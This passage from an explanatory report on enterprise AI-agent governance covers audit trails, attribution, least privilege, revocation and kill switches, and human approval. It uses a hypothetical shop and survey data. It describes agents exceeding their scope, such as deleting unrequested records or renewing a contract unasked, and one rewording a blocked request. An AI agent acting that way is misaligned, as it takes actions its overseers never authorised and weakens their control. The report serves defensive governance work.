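Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers each scan found, and $m$ is the number that both found. The estimate is 180 agents, of which 30 remain unseen. Chance alone adds some uncertainty. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1 n_2 (n_1-m)(n_2-m)}{m^3}} \approx 9.5$$

so a 95% range for the total runs from about 161 to 199, or from 11 to 49 unseen agents.

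The method assumes that an agent's chance of appearing in the audit doesn't depend on whether it appears in the identity records, but in practice it often does. A well-documented agent on the company's main platform will tend to appear in both, while one that an employee put together in a hurry will tend to be missing from both. This makes the overlap $m$ larger than it would be by chance, and because $m$ is in the denominator, the estimate is too low.

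The extreme case is an agent that neither scan can find. Suppose the company has another 40 agents on employees' own devices, under personal accounts. They appear in neither list, so all three numbers stay the same and the estimate is still 180. The real total is 220, so 70 agents are unseen, not 30. Repeating the two scans every week wouldn't reveal the error.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If the company misses ten matches because the agents have different names in the two lists, the overlap falls to 50 and the estimate rises to 216. Two scans that cover different places, such as laptops and cloud servers, will hardly overlap and can produce a total that is far too high. The method works best when both scans search the same places in different ways, and even then it estimates only the agents in those places.

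To learn about the rest, the company could pick employees at random and go through their work with them. Suppose it has 400 employees, checks 20, and finds a total of two agents that both scans missed. A simple projection gives 40 such agents company-wide, but with only two found, the real figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 145. Employees also have to be willing to mention their agents, and they probably won't be if the last person who did lost a useful tool.

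## Auditability: tracing an action to an agent and a person

A company that has found all its agents may still not know what they did last week. Someone has to work that out from records, and people use the word "auditability" for several abilities that a company can have separately:

- Logging means that a system records each event, such as a login or a deletion.
- End-to-end session tracing links all the events in one piece of work, from the first instruction to the result, even if they happened in different systems.
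- Attribution, or traceability, connects an action to the agent that took it and to the person or system it acted for.
- Auditability in the strict sense means that the company can show all this to an outsider from records it has kept, so that the outsider doesn't have to take its word.

A company can log every deletion in its database without knowing which agent made it. Even if it does know, it may not be able to convince an auditor.

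### The deleted customer record

Suppose Nora, a clerk at the online shop, asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records. A father and son are both named J. Martin and live at the same address, but have separate accounts. The agent treats the accounts as duplicates and deletes the son's record, number 4471. The next day the son asks where his order history has gone, and the head of support opens the database log. The entry she finds depends on which identity the agent used.

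| Field in the log | Shared service account | Nora's login | Agent's own identity, with a record of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:11 | 14:02:11 | 14:02:11 |
| Action | Delete customer 4471 | Delete customer 4471 | Delete customer 4471 |
| Account | support-service | nora | merge-agent |
| Acting for | (blank) | (blank) | nora |
| Task | (blank) | (blank) | Merge duplicates, request 812 |

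With the shared account, she learns only that one of the several programs using "support-service" deleted the record. She can look in the agent's own log, if it has one, for a deletion at 14:02:11. This will often work, but it fails if the two systems' clocks disagree, if two programs were deleting records at that moment, or if someone has cleared the agent's log. Even a match identifies only the agent, so she would still have to ask around to find out who gave it the task.

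Using Nora's login is worse in one respect, because the log entry looks complete. It names Nora and nothing in it suggests that software did the deleting, so she may get the blame for a deletion she never saw. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log an agent's calls exactly as they log the user's own.

The paper's remedy is a credential that identifies both Nora and the agent. When Nora starts the task, the shop's identity service gives the agent a token, a short signed statement that Nora authorised the work and that this agent is doing it. (In JSON Web Tokens, a common format, an "act" field can hold the agent's identity.) The agent sends the token with its request to delete the record. The database checks the token and copies both names into the log.

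Even this entry leaves out the agent's owner. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which ties an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. Nora delegated the task, but the head of support owns the agent. If the agent's rule for spotting duplicates ignores birth dates, the head of support is more responsible for the mistake than Nora is. When an agent does something unintended, only 6% of respondents in the Aembit survey hold the user who started it responsible, according to Baron, and 15% don't know who is responsible.

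The entry also shows only that Nora asked for a merge; the agent chose record 4471. *SARC* (2026), which proposes a framework for governing agents, warns that a log can have the right form and still fail to show who acted for whom and with what authority. If a summary records only that "the agent decided" something, nobody can tell whether a person delegated that decision or the agent made it alone. To find out, the head of support needs a trace of the whole session, including Nora's instruction, the search that returned both Martins, and any approval before the deletion.

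Companies use all of these arrangements. In the Aembit survey, 43% used shared accounts and 31% used human users' identities, the two arrangements that cause the head of support the most trouble. The most common choice was a workload identity, which puts the application's name in the log. The results of the EMA survey were much better. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 54.5% require a unique identity for every agent and enforce the rule, 32.2% have the rule but enforce it inconsistently, and only 3% said that agents share or inherit credentials.

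Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. EMA's respondents seem to have picked one answer each, so a company with a rule and a dozen exceptions would be counted in the 32.2%. In the Aembit survey, the same company could select both dedicated identities and shared accounts. EMA also surveyed only larger organisations. Even with a unique identity, the head of support can trace the action only to "merge-agent", and she needs the record of delegation to trace it to Nora.

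### Agents that pass work to other agents

Nora's agent might hand the deletion to a specialist database agent. The database log would then contain the second agent's name and perhaps nothing about the first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging every such handover with the calling agent's identity, the task, the authorisation token, the time and the outcome. Each entry also includes identifiers for the whole workflow and for the task that made the call. An investigator can use these identifiers to trace the deletion back to Nora's request, provided every agent in the chain keeps such a log.

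Salt Labs, part of the vendor Salt Security, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 77% of the respondents have agents that chain actions across other agents, tools and APIs in sequences no single team designed.

Chains that span several companies are harder to follow. If the shop's agent passes a task to an agent at its helpdesk supplier, which calls another at a mailing company, each of the three companies holds only part of the trail. *AI Identity* (2026) says that no standard makes their logs consistent or puts them in compatible formats. Some proposals would have both sides sign each handover, so that anyone in the chain could check where the authority came from, but the paper describes them as not yet ready for production. A later review, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), describes several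 designs that tie authority to a single operation. By comparison, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard for communication between agents, covers only authentication and broad permissions.

### How many companies can trace agents' actions

Of the Strata respondents, 28% could reliably trace agents' actions in all environments, 46% only in some and 9% not at all, while 16% were unsure. Cloud Security Alliance also reports that 45% had end-to-end session tracing and 43% had context-aware audit logging, which records an action and its circumstances. Another 19% had none of these controls, and 17% didn't know.

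These answers suggest that session tracing doesn't guarantee attribution. Of all respondents, 45% had session tracing but only 28% could attribute actions everywhere, so at least 17% had tracing without full attribution. Some of them probably trace sessions only on their main platform. Others may have detailed traces that end at a shared account.

The 28% may overstate how many respondents can trace an action to a person, because the question was about tracing to a human *or system*. A respondent whose logs record only "support-service" could truthfully say yes, since that is a system. Strata Identity's account of the survey replaces "human or system" with "a human sponsor", which is a harder test than the one respondents answered.

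Salt Labs used a stricter standard and got a lower figure, with only 12.5% of respondents able to consistently trace the complete path of every agent, from the initial instruction through tools and APIs to the outcome. More than six in ten thought they would need hours or days of manual work to reconstruct what one agent did the previous day.

### How 69% can trace what 68% can't clearly distinguish

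In the Aembit survey, 68% of respondents could not "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from humans', but 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to "the underlying context or initiator". These results look incompatible, yet at least 37% of respondents must have given both answers.

Nora's login shows how both can be true. The log entry correctly identifies her as the initiator, but nobody can tell from it whether she or the agent deleted the record. A company that runs all its agents under employees' logins could therefore trace every action to an initiator and still not know which actions the agents took. "Context" is also vague, since tracing the deletion to "the weekly clean-up" would count as finding a context even if it didn't identify a person.

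The 69% combines 25% who agreed strongly with 44% who agreed "somewhat", which is an easy answer to give to an agree-or-disagree item. The 25% is close to Strata's 28% and is probably a better estimate than the 69% of how many companies trust their tracing.

About a third of respondents said they can tell agents from humans very clearly. The other 68% chose a lower answer, and they range from companies with minor doubts to companies with no idea. The Cloud Security Alliance dropped the word "very" from the headline of its press release, and ITPro later wrote that 68% "can't accurately identify" agent activity, although a respondent who can usually tell the two apart would also count towards that figure.

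### What an auditor needs

An auditor would want to know whether the deletion broke a rule. Say the shop's rule is that an agent may delete a customer record only after a clerk has approved that particular deletion. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, point out that there are three possible verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or nobody can decide from the record. Write $\pi$ for the rule, $\mathcal{L}$ for the log and $\bot$ for "undecidable". If the rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, then

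$$\pi(\mathcal{L}) = \bot$$

The log entries in the shop's table have no field for approvals, so the auditor can't reach a verdict, and no number of additional entries of the same kind would change that. Nian and colleagues concede that this is not a deep result, but it means that a company should decide which rules it wants to check before it designs its logs. A company that logs whatever its software produces may find out too late that it has the wrong fields.

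The auditor also needs to see what happened around the action. Suppose a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt at the deletion, the agent reworded its request, and a clerk approved the second attempt. A log that recorded only the approval and the deletion would make the case look routine.

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has changed the log. Nian and colleagues rank logs from weakest to strongest: logs that anyone can edit unnoticed, logs that only accept new entries, logs with hashes, and logs with signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. If each entry contains the hash of the one before it, changing "merge-agent" to "nora" in an old entry breaks every later link. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute the hashes, so a digital signature adds protection, as long as the administrator doesn't also hold the signing key. Neither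 technique shows that an entry was true when the system wrote it.

This kind of protection doesn't have to slow agents down much. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But only two of the existing approaches they reviewed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

Privacy is a more awkward constraint. The easiest way to document the deletion would be to keep a full copy of record 4471 in the log, but that would defeat the purpose if the customer had asked the shop to erase his data. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs for the vendor Trellix. The most common barrier to detecting insider incidents, named by 46%, was privacy, legal and compliance limits on monitoring, and 79% said that AI makes such incidents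 slower and more complicated to investigate.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that 84% of respondents in the Strata survey doubted they could pass a compliance audit of agents' behaviour or access controls. That figure seems to include people who had some confidence. Strata Identity writes that less than half of respondents felt "somewhat confident" of passing. If that means a share in the forties, most of these people must be among the 84%, since only 16% are outside it. The share who had little or no confidence, or didn't know, might then be nearer 40%.

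Just over 46% of EMA's respondents said they would have trouble compiling a full record of what one particular agent had done in the past 30 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This question is better than the one about passing an audit because respondents could test their answers. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* explains that a company in this position has to investigate by hand what an agent accessed and what needs reversing, if it can do so at all. Companies that can produce the record may still not be ready for an audit. For example, 30 days of complete entries from the shop's database would not show whether a clerk approved the deletion.

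Proving that an agent caused an incident is even harder. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites a February 2026 survey of 300 enterprise leaders by Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. Only 26% of the leaders were very confident that they could prove this.

### What an audit trail cannot do

A log helps explain an action afterwards but does not prevent it, so even the best log would not have saved record 4471. The shop can restore the record if it has a backup, but it can't get a leaked file back. Some companies still seem to rely on logs. In the Aembit survey, 39% selected "logging and post-action monitoring only" among their safeguards for high-impact or sensitive agent actions. Respondents could select several safeguards, so some may have overlooked the word "only".

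How much an audit trail limits damage depends on how soon someone reads it. In a 2026 Delinea survey, fewer than one in five organisations caught their most recent case of an agent exceeding its intended scope while it was happening, and detection often took a day or longer, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026). An agent that logs every deletion correctly could still delete thousands of records in a day if its rule for spotting duplicates is wrong.

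The head of support also can't tell from the trail why the language model chose as it did. She can see that the agent searched by name and address, got two results and deleted one, so she can add birth dates to the rule to prevent the same mistake with another father and son. To protect the Martins, she would have had to remove the agent's permission to delete records, or make it wait for a clerk's approval, before Nora gave it the task.

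## Control: limiting and stopping an agent

A company controls an agent by setting limits before it starts and by stopping it if it goes wrong. Both matter because an agent's permissions rarely match its job exactly. The head of support wants the merge agent only to remove duplicate customer records. That is its intended scope, but its database account may be able to delete any record. If the agent treats customers who haven't ordered for two years as clutter and tries to delete their records too, the database will carry out every request.

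This would be a scope violation. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) uses the term for any case where an agent goes beyond its intended task, authority or access. Its example is a procurement agent that should only suggest suppliers but emails one to request a quote. Both agents use permissions they already hold, so neither has to break into anything.

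### Limits set beforehand

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its task requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national agencies, gives the counterexample of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings but needs only those of the person asking. The shop could let the merge agent hide records instead of deleting them. The agent could still tidy the customer list, and a clerk could easily restore record 4471.

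Least privilege can't remove access that the task needs. The refund agent has to be able to pay refunds, so it can also pay the wrong ones. Permissions also become outdated. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the requests come from a trusted agent.

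The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when the job is done. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that exchanges the token from Nora's request for a narrower credential, which works briefly, on one system, for one kind of action. A stolen copy will probably be useless within hours, but until the credential expires, it allows as much as a permanent one with the same permissions. An agent that deletes 20 records a minute can delete 200 before a ten-minute credential expires, and it may be able to request another.

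With runtime authorisation, a system checks an agent's permission each time the agent tries to act. Suppose the refund agent connects to the payment system at 9:00 and the head of support withdraws the agent's permission to pay at 9:30. The system would refuse the next refund. If it had checked permission only when the agent connected, the agent could keep paying refunds until the session ended.

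A runtime check can also depend on circumstances, such as how many refunds the agent has paid in the past hour. But somebody has to write a rule that captures what the company wants. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. To stop the renewal, the company needs a rule that ties payments to approved invoices or refers new commitments to a person. Permissions that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email can leak the records, even if each request passes its own check.

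OpenAI recommends placing such checks as close as possible to the system they protect. The payment system should refuse a refund over $50 even if a customer has tricked the agent into requesting it.

### How many companies set these limits

Excess access seems to be common. In Aembit's survey, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often get too much access, and Baron reports that about half said their agents inherit access meant for a person or another system (33% sometimes, 19% often).

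In the EMA survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents did not have excessive access, which appears to contradict this. But only 32.7% gave agents least privilege, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so at least 61% must have been confident without using the method that would best justify their confidence. TechInformed reports that 38% gave new agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. These respondents could be right about older agents whose access a reviewer has already cut, but a new agent would probably have too much access until its first review.

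The 74% and the 94% also come from different questions. The Aembit statement, as Baron reports it, is about agents in general, while EMA asked respondents about their own agents, and people often believe that a common problem mainly affects others. Both figures include everyone who answered "somewhat". The 32.7% deserves more weight because it describes what companies do.

Runtime authorisation is about as rare as least privilege. In the EMA survey, 34.2% checked authorisation when an agent attempted an action, while 38% relied on periodic policy reviews and 21% on standing permissions. In the Aembit survey, 32% used runtime checks as a safeguard for sensitive or high-impact actions, fewer than selected policy-based restrictions (59%), human approval (53%) or logging only (39%). A "policy-based restriction" could be a rule that the payment system enforces or a written rule in the staff handbook,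 so the 59% may overstate how many companies enforce restrictions technically. Christopher Steffen, who wrote EMA's report, likewise told Infosecurity Magazine that the gap is between what companies write down and what they enforce.

The Cloud Security Alliance reports that when an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of companies in the Token Security survey require human approval for the action, 24% require a log entry and only 11% block the action automatically. Requiring approval also stops the action until someone consents, so about half of the respondents interrupt the agent in some way. Respondents may not have counted ordinary refusals in the 11%. For example, if a payment system rejects a $500 refund because the agent's limit is $50, the shop has blocked a violation, but a respondent might think of it as an error message.

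In the same survey, 66% said they had clear guardrails that define agents' boundaries. Many companies have apparently defined boundaries without blocking the agents that cross them. To block violations, a company also needs software that can recognise them. For example, a database will let an agent delete an inactive customer unless someone has added a rule against it.

### Stopping a running agent

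Suppose a clerk notices that the merge agent is deleting inactive customers. The table lists four ways to stop it and the share of Aembit respondents who use each.

| Method | Share | Effect on the merge agent | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke its tokens | 49% | The database refuses new requests once it learns of the revocation | Deletions already under way continue, and the agent may obtain a new token |
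| Disable its identity | 49% | The agent can't log in again | Existing tokens may work until they expire |
| Shut down its environment | 42% | The program stops | Its tokens and permissions remain valid, and work it passed to other agents continues |
| Change its access policy in real time | 33% | The agent loses the right to delete but can still search | The change has no immediate effect on systems that check only at the start |

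OpenAI warns that stopping a program and revoking its authority are separate operations, so the shop has to do both and then check whether another agent is still working on the task. Baron treats shutting down the environment as a blunt measure and a sign that companies lack controls on agents' identities. That may be true of some companies, but respondents could select several methods, and a company that shuts down the environment and also revokes the tokens is doing what OpenAI recommends.

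Revocation is easier when each agent has its own identity. If the merge agent uses the shared "support-service" account, disabling that account also stops every other program that uses it, so the head of support may hesitate. If the agent uses Nora's login, disabling that login locks Nora out too. Short-lived credentials also help, because any token the administrator overlooks will soon expire, though none of these methods restores the deleted customer records.

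Another 37% of the Aembit respondents use workflow automation to block further activity, 21% rely only on manual review and intervention, and 7% have no clear mechanism. Only 29% were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, while 35% were moderately confident and 36% were slightly confident, not confident or unsure.

Kiteworks, a vendor of secure data exchange, has asked companies whether they have a "kill switch" for AI. In the survey behind its December 2025 forecast, 40% did. That survey covered 225 security and risk leaders, according to Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026). In a follow-up survey of 459 respondents in the second quarter of 2026, 30% had "formally deployed" one. The stricter wording may explain the drop. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* reports only 21%, perhaps because it counts only kill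 switches that companies have tested. Only 7% of Aembit respondents had no clear way to stop an agent, which makes all these shares look low, but a company that can disable an agent's account may not call that a kill switch.

Kiteworks also reports that 23% of organisations running AI in production have never tested their termination process from start to finish. For a simple test, the shop could run the merge agent on copied data, order a stop without warning the administrator, and measure the time from the order to the last deletion. OpenAI recommends holding response drills before granting agents broad autonomy.

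### How often agents exceed their scope or cause incidents

Three of the surveys measured how often agents go wrong.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zenity | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% |
| Token Security | An agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
| Zenity | Agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes" | 53% |
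| EMA | An agent has acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |

The two 65% figures match by coincidence, since one counts incidents and the other counts scope violations. Either can happen without the other. If someone steals the refund agent's key and uses it, that is an incident, although the agent did nothing wrong. An agent that emails a supplier for an unwanted quote exceeds its scope but probably harms nobody.

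The figures for scope violations differ less than they seem to. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 53% of Zenity respondents had known violations and only 8% answered "never". The other 39% must have given another answer, such as a higher frequency or "don't know". The share with at least one known violation is therefore between 53% and 92%, a range that includes EMA's 65%. EMA's larger organisations also probably have more agents, and so more chances for a violation.

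TechInformed splits EMA's 65% into 29% who reported a measurable impact on their organisation and 36% who reported a near miss. Better monitoring can raise these numbers, as it can raise the number of unknown agents discovered. Just over a third of respondents knew of no violation, and some of them may not have looked.

The gap between the two incident rates, 47% and 65%, is harder to explain. The Zenity figure covers security incidents, which might exclude an agent that slows the order system by mistake. The Token Security figure covers "AI agent-related incidents", a broader term, and respondents listed operational disruption among the consequences. The two groups of volunteers may also have differed in how many agents they ran or how closely they watched them. Timing probably explains little, because CSA ran the Token Security survey only two to four months after the Zenity survey, and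 both asked about the past year.

The surveys differ even more on harm. In the Token Security survey, 61% reported data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial losses, and no respondent said there was no material impact. These percentages presumably cover only respondents who had an incident, since the others had no impact to report. If so, 65% of all respondents had a harmful incident, more than twice EMA's 29%. It is suspicious that nobody reported a harmless incident. Respondents may have counted only harmful events as incidents, or the list of answers may have encouraged them to pick some kind of harm.

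EMA's 29% is probably the more careful measure because respondents could report near misses separately. But it leaves out harm from agents that stayed within their scope, and the sample includes organisations that were still evaluating agents.

### Whether visibility or enforcement should come first

The damage a runaway agent does depends on how fast it works and how soon the company notices and stops it. If the agent takes $r$ harmful actions a minute, and the company needs $t_d$ minutes to detect the problem and $t_s$ minutes to stop it, the number of harmful actions is

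$$N = r(t_d + t_s)$$

Suppose the merge agent deletes 20 inactive customer records a minute. It will have deleted 100 records if the shop contains it in 5 minutes, and 4,800 if containment takes 4 hours. In the EMA survey, 32.2% said they could detect and contain a violation automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual steps. In the Zenity survey, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, 58% took five hours or longer to detect and respond, enough time for the merge agent to delete at least 6,000 records.

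In the same article, the Cloud Security Alliance argues for visibility because companies can't enforce policies on agents they don't know exist, although it also calls for enforcement at runtime. The formula gives another reason for visibility. If the shop takes 4 hours to notice the problem and 10 minutes to stop the agent, it loses 5,000 records. An instant kill switch would save 200 of them, but noticing the problem in 5 minutes would save 4,700.

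The Aembit respondents' priorities for using more agents safely seem to fit this, since 52% chose real-time visibility and only 24% chose an immediate kill switch. Baron infers that lasting control depends more on visibility and clear identities than on emergency shutdown. But respondents may have chosen what they lacked, and many could already disable an agent's identity. Two other kinds of enforcement, short-lived access and better guardrails against misuse through prompts, also ranked above a kill switch. Asked about future concerns, respondents put preventing excessive access first (59%), ahead of monitoring access patterns across environments (36%).

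*Agents Without Guardrails* (Dasher, 2026) argues that logging is not enough, because an agent can take hundreds or thousands of actions while a security team investigates an alert. Dasher is a marketing executive at Cequence, which sells a gateway that enforces limits on agents, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre also warns that agents can outpace human monitoring. The argument is strongest for fast agents. A refund agent that handles 1,000 refunds a month pays fewer than two an hour, so a 4-hour delay would normally affect about six refunds.

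Limits also work when nobody is watching. If the database accepts no more than 50 deletions a day from the merge agent, the shop can lose at most 50 records on the first day. The shop still needs monitoring, because the agent could delete another 50 the next day, but its staff have much longer to notice the problem. A daily limit doesn't prevent damage that takes only one action, such as emailing the whole customer list to the wrong address.

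A company can enforce some limits on agents it doesn't know about. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends denying access to any agent or key that is not in a trusted registry. A payment system that follows this rule would reject an unregistered agent's first request, and the rejection would reveal that the agent exists. The check fails if the agent uses an employee's login.

Visibility has to come first when a company doesn't yet know what an agent needs. The head of support might limit the merge agent to proposing changes for two weeks, see which records and functions it uses, and then remove its access to everything else. But many companies seem to have put more effort into monitoring agents than into limiting them. In Kiteworks' earlier survey, 58% had continuous monitoring, while 37% had technical limits that restrict an agent to its purpose.

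Whether the shop should start with limits or logs depends on what an agent can reach. The shop should limit access to its payment system and customer database before it connects any agent to them, because a single mistake there can be expensive. For an agent that only sorts tickets, the shop can start with logs and add limits as problems appear. If agents are already running, the shop could start by restricting those two systems to registered identities. This will probably break some useful agents that nobody registered, so the shop should announce the change in advance and make registration quick.

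## Human approval in place of monitoring

Limits require someone to decide in advance what an agent may do. The shop could instead have a clerk decide at the time. Human approval means that a person must consent before an agent's action goes ahead. Companies often call this "human-in-the-loop", but they use the phrase for several arrangements. Nora could oversee the merge agent in four ways:

- She approves every action. If the agent finds 60 pairs of duplicate records, she answers at least 60 requests.
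- She approves a plan. The agent describes how it will choose and merge the records, she agrees once, and it does the rest without asking. The coding agent Devin offers this, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).
- She approves only risky actions, such as deleting a customer who has placed an order this year.
- She watches the agent work and can pause it.

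Watching isn't strictly approval, because the agent continues unless Nora stops it. At 20 deletions a minute, she would have three seconds to judge each one. Approving a plan takes much less time, but "merge accounts with the same name and address" sounds sensible and would still have deleted the younger J. Martin's record. Nora can spot a bad goal by reading the plan, but she usually has to look at the individual case to know whether a deletion is wrong.

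Software developers also oversee agents in ways that involve no approval. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes them setting limits beforehand, drafting plans with the agent, watching it work and correcting the results afterwards.

Companies most often reserve human approval for risky actions, as 53% did in the Token Security survey. Another 24% relied on it for most tasks, and 13% reported fully autonomous agents, according to the trade publication The Paypers.

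### What companies want a person to approve

In the Strata survey, 20% of respondents rated human-in-the-loop oversight as essential and 48% as very important. CSA reports the combined figure of 68%. Respondents required human approval for access to sensitive data (69%), system changes (68%), financial transactions (62%) and granting permissions (51%).

The Cloud Security Alliance calls reliance on human approval "a symptom, not a strategy" because it thinks approval makes up for weak visibility. Companies may instead require approval because the stakes are high, which would justify it even with perfect monitoring.

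The rival explanation is clearly right about actions nobody can undo. If an agent emails the customer list to the wrong address, even perfect monitoring can only record the leak. CSA's explanation works better for actions the shop can quickly notice and reverse. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. It also recommends drafts, trial runs and recycle bins, which leave fewer irreversible steps to confirm.

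CSA's percentages don't show which explanation is right, because all four kinds of action are high-stakes and both explanations predict high numbers. A question about a harmless action, such as sorting tickets, would be a better test. A company that requires approval even for that is probably making up for not being able to see what its agents do. The 24% who require approval for most tasks may include such companies, as well as beginners and companies whose agents do mostly risky work.

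The low figure for permissions is odd under either explanation. An agent that can grant permissions may be able to widen its own access, which is dangerous and hard to track. Perhaps many respondents don't let agents grant permissions, so they have nothing to approve.

### Whether approval scales

CSA also argues that approval becomes a bottleneck as companies add agents. If a company has $n$ agents that each take $a$ actions a day, and people review a share $f$ of those actions for $m$ minutes each, the work in hours per day is

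$$H = \frac{n \times a \times f \times m}{60}$$

Suppose a company has 100 agents, each agent takes 20 actions a day, and each action takes 2 minutes to review. Reviewing everything would take about 67 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than eight people. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth would take 6.7 hours, which one person could manage. Selective approval can work for a company of this size, but with 1,000 agents, reviewing the riskiest tenth would again take about 67 hours a day.

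Faster reviews would help, but reviewers can miss many violations. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed volunteers as they approved or refused agents' requests. With a short prompt, the median decision took 16 seconds, a speed at which reviewing all 2,000 of the company's daily actions would take about 9 hours. But the same volunteers approved 55% of the requests that broke the user's instructions.

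The formula also leaves out some work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that reducing supervision moves the checking elsewhere. People still have to decide beforehand which actions need confirmation, and check the results and repair any damage afterwards. Approval also adds delay. A refund request that the agent sends at 2 a.m. may wait until a clerk arrives at 9, even if the review takes only a few seconds.

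### Approval fatigue

Reviewers may also stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask users for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 3% of the commands were harmful, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, which suggests they engage more with plans than with commands. But someone may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they noticed a danger. To measure vigilance, researchers need to know which requests were bad.

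Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The decline looks like fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They also had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic published the result to support making an automated check the default. That check blocked 89% of the same commands, but Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

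*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also suggests that fatigue is only part of the explanation. Yan analysed the decisions of 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. In the experiment, each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the task.

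One group of 34 people had to approve or reject all 18 actions, and they approved 40% of the overreaching ones. For another group of 44, a language model approved eight required actions and left the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, for people to decide. This group still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people noticeably more careful, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone.

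Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. In the first group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group's approval rate for overreach falls to 32%.

A third group of 35 participants set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that the agent asked about. Yan didn't randomise the assignment of some participants in this group, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable. The result is still a warning for companies whose policies require human approval, because these policies leave the decision to whoever answers the prompt.

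Anthropic's testers stopped 14% of bad requests, while the first group in Yan's study stopped 60%. The difference may be partly because Anthropic showed each tester one dangerous prompt among many harmless ones, while more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach. Bad requests are probably rare in most companies too, so the lower figure is a useful warning. But a clerk responsible for real payments has more reason to check requests carefully than a paid tester does.

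### Automation bias

Even a reviewer who looks closely can also trust the agent too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI-generated annotations. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude toward AI.

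*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people review a coding agent's finished work. Thirty-six participants each completed six programming tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants were told in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

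A visible failure may restore attention briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had openly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed a task correctly in between. These samples are small, but one bad refund might likewise make the shop's clerks more careful only for a short time.

Watching an agent live has mixed effects. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants used websites with manipulative designs, doing eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent. Hossain and colleagues summarise such research as showing that oversight helps people avoid these tricks but narrows their attention and adds to their mental load.

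Weak reviewing can also make an agent look more accurate than it is. At Alder, the hypothetical shop, the agent gets 10% of its 1,000 monthly refunds wrong, or about 100. If the clerks catch 14% of those mistakes, the manager sees 14 corrections and may conclude that the error rate is 1.4%. She might then remove the approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

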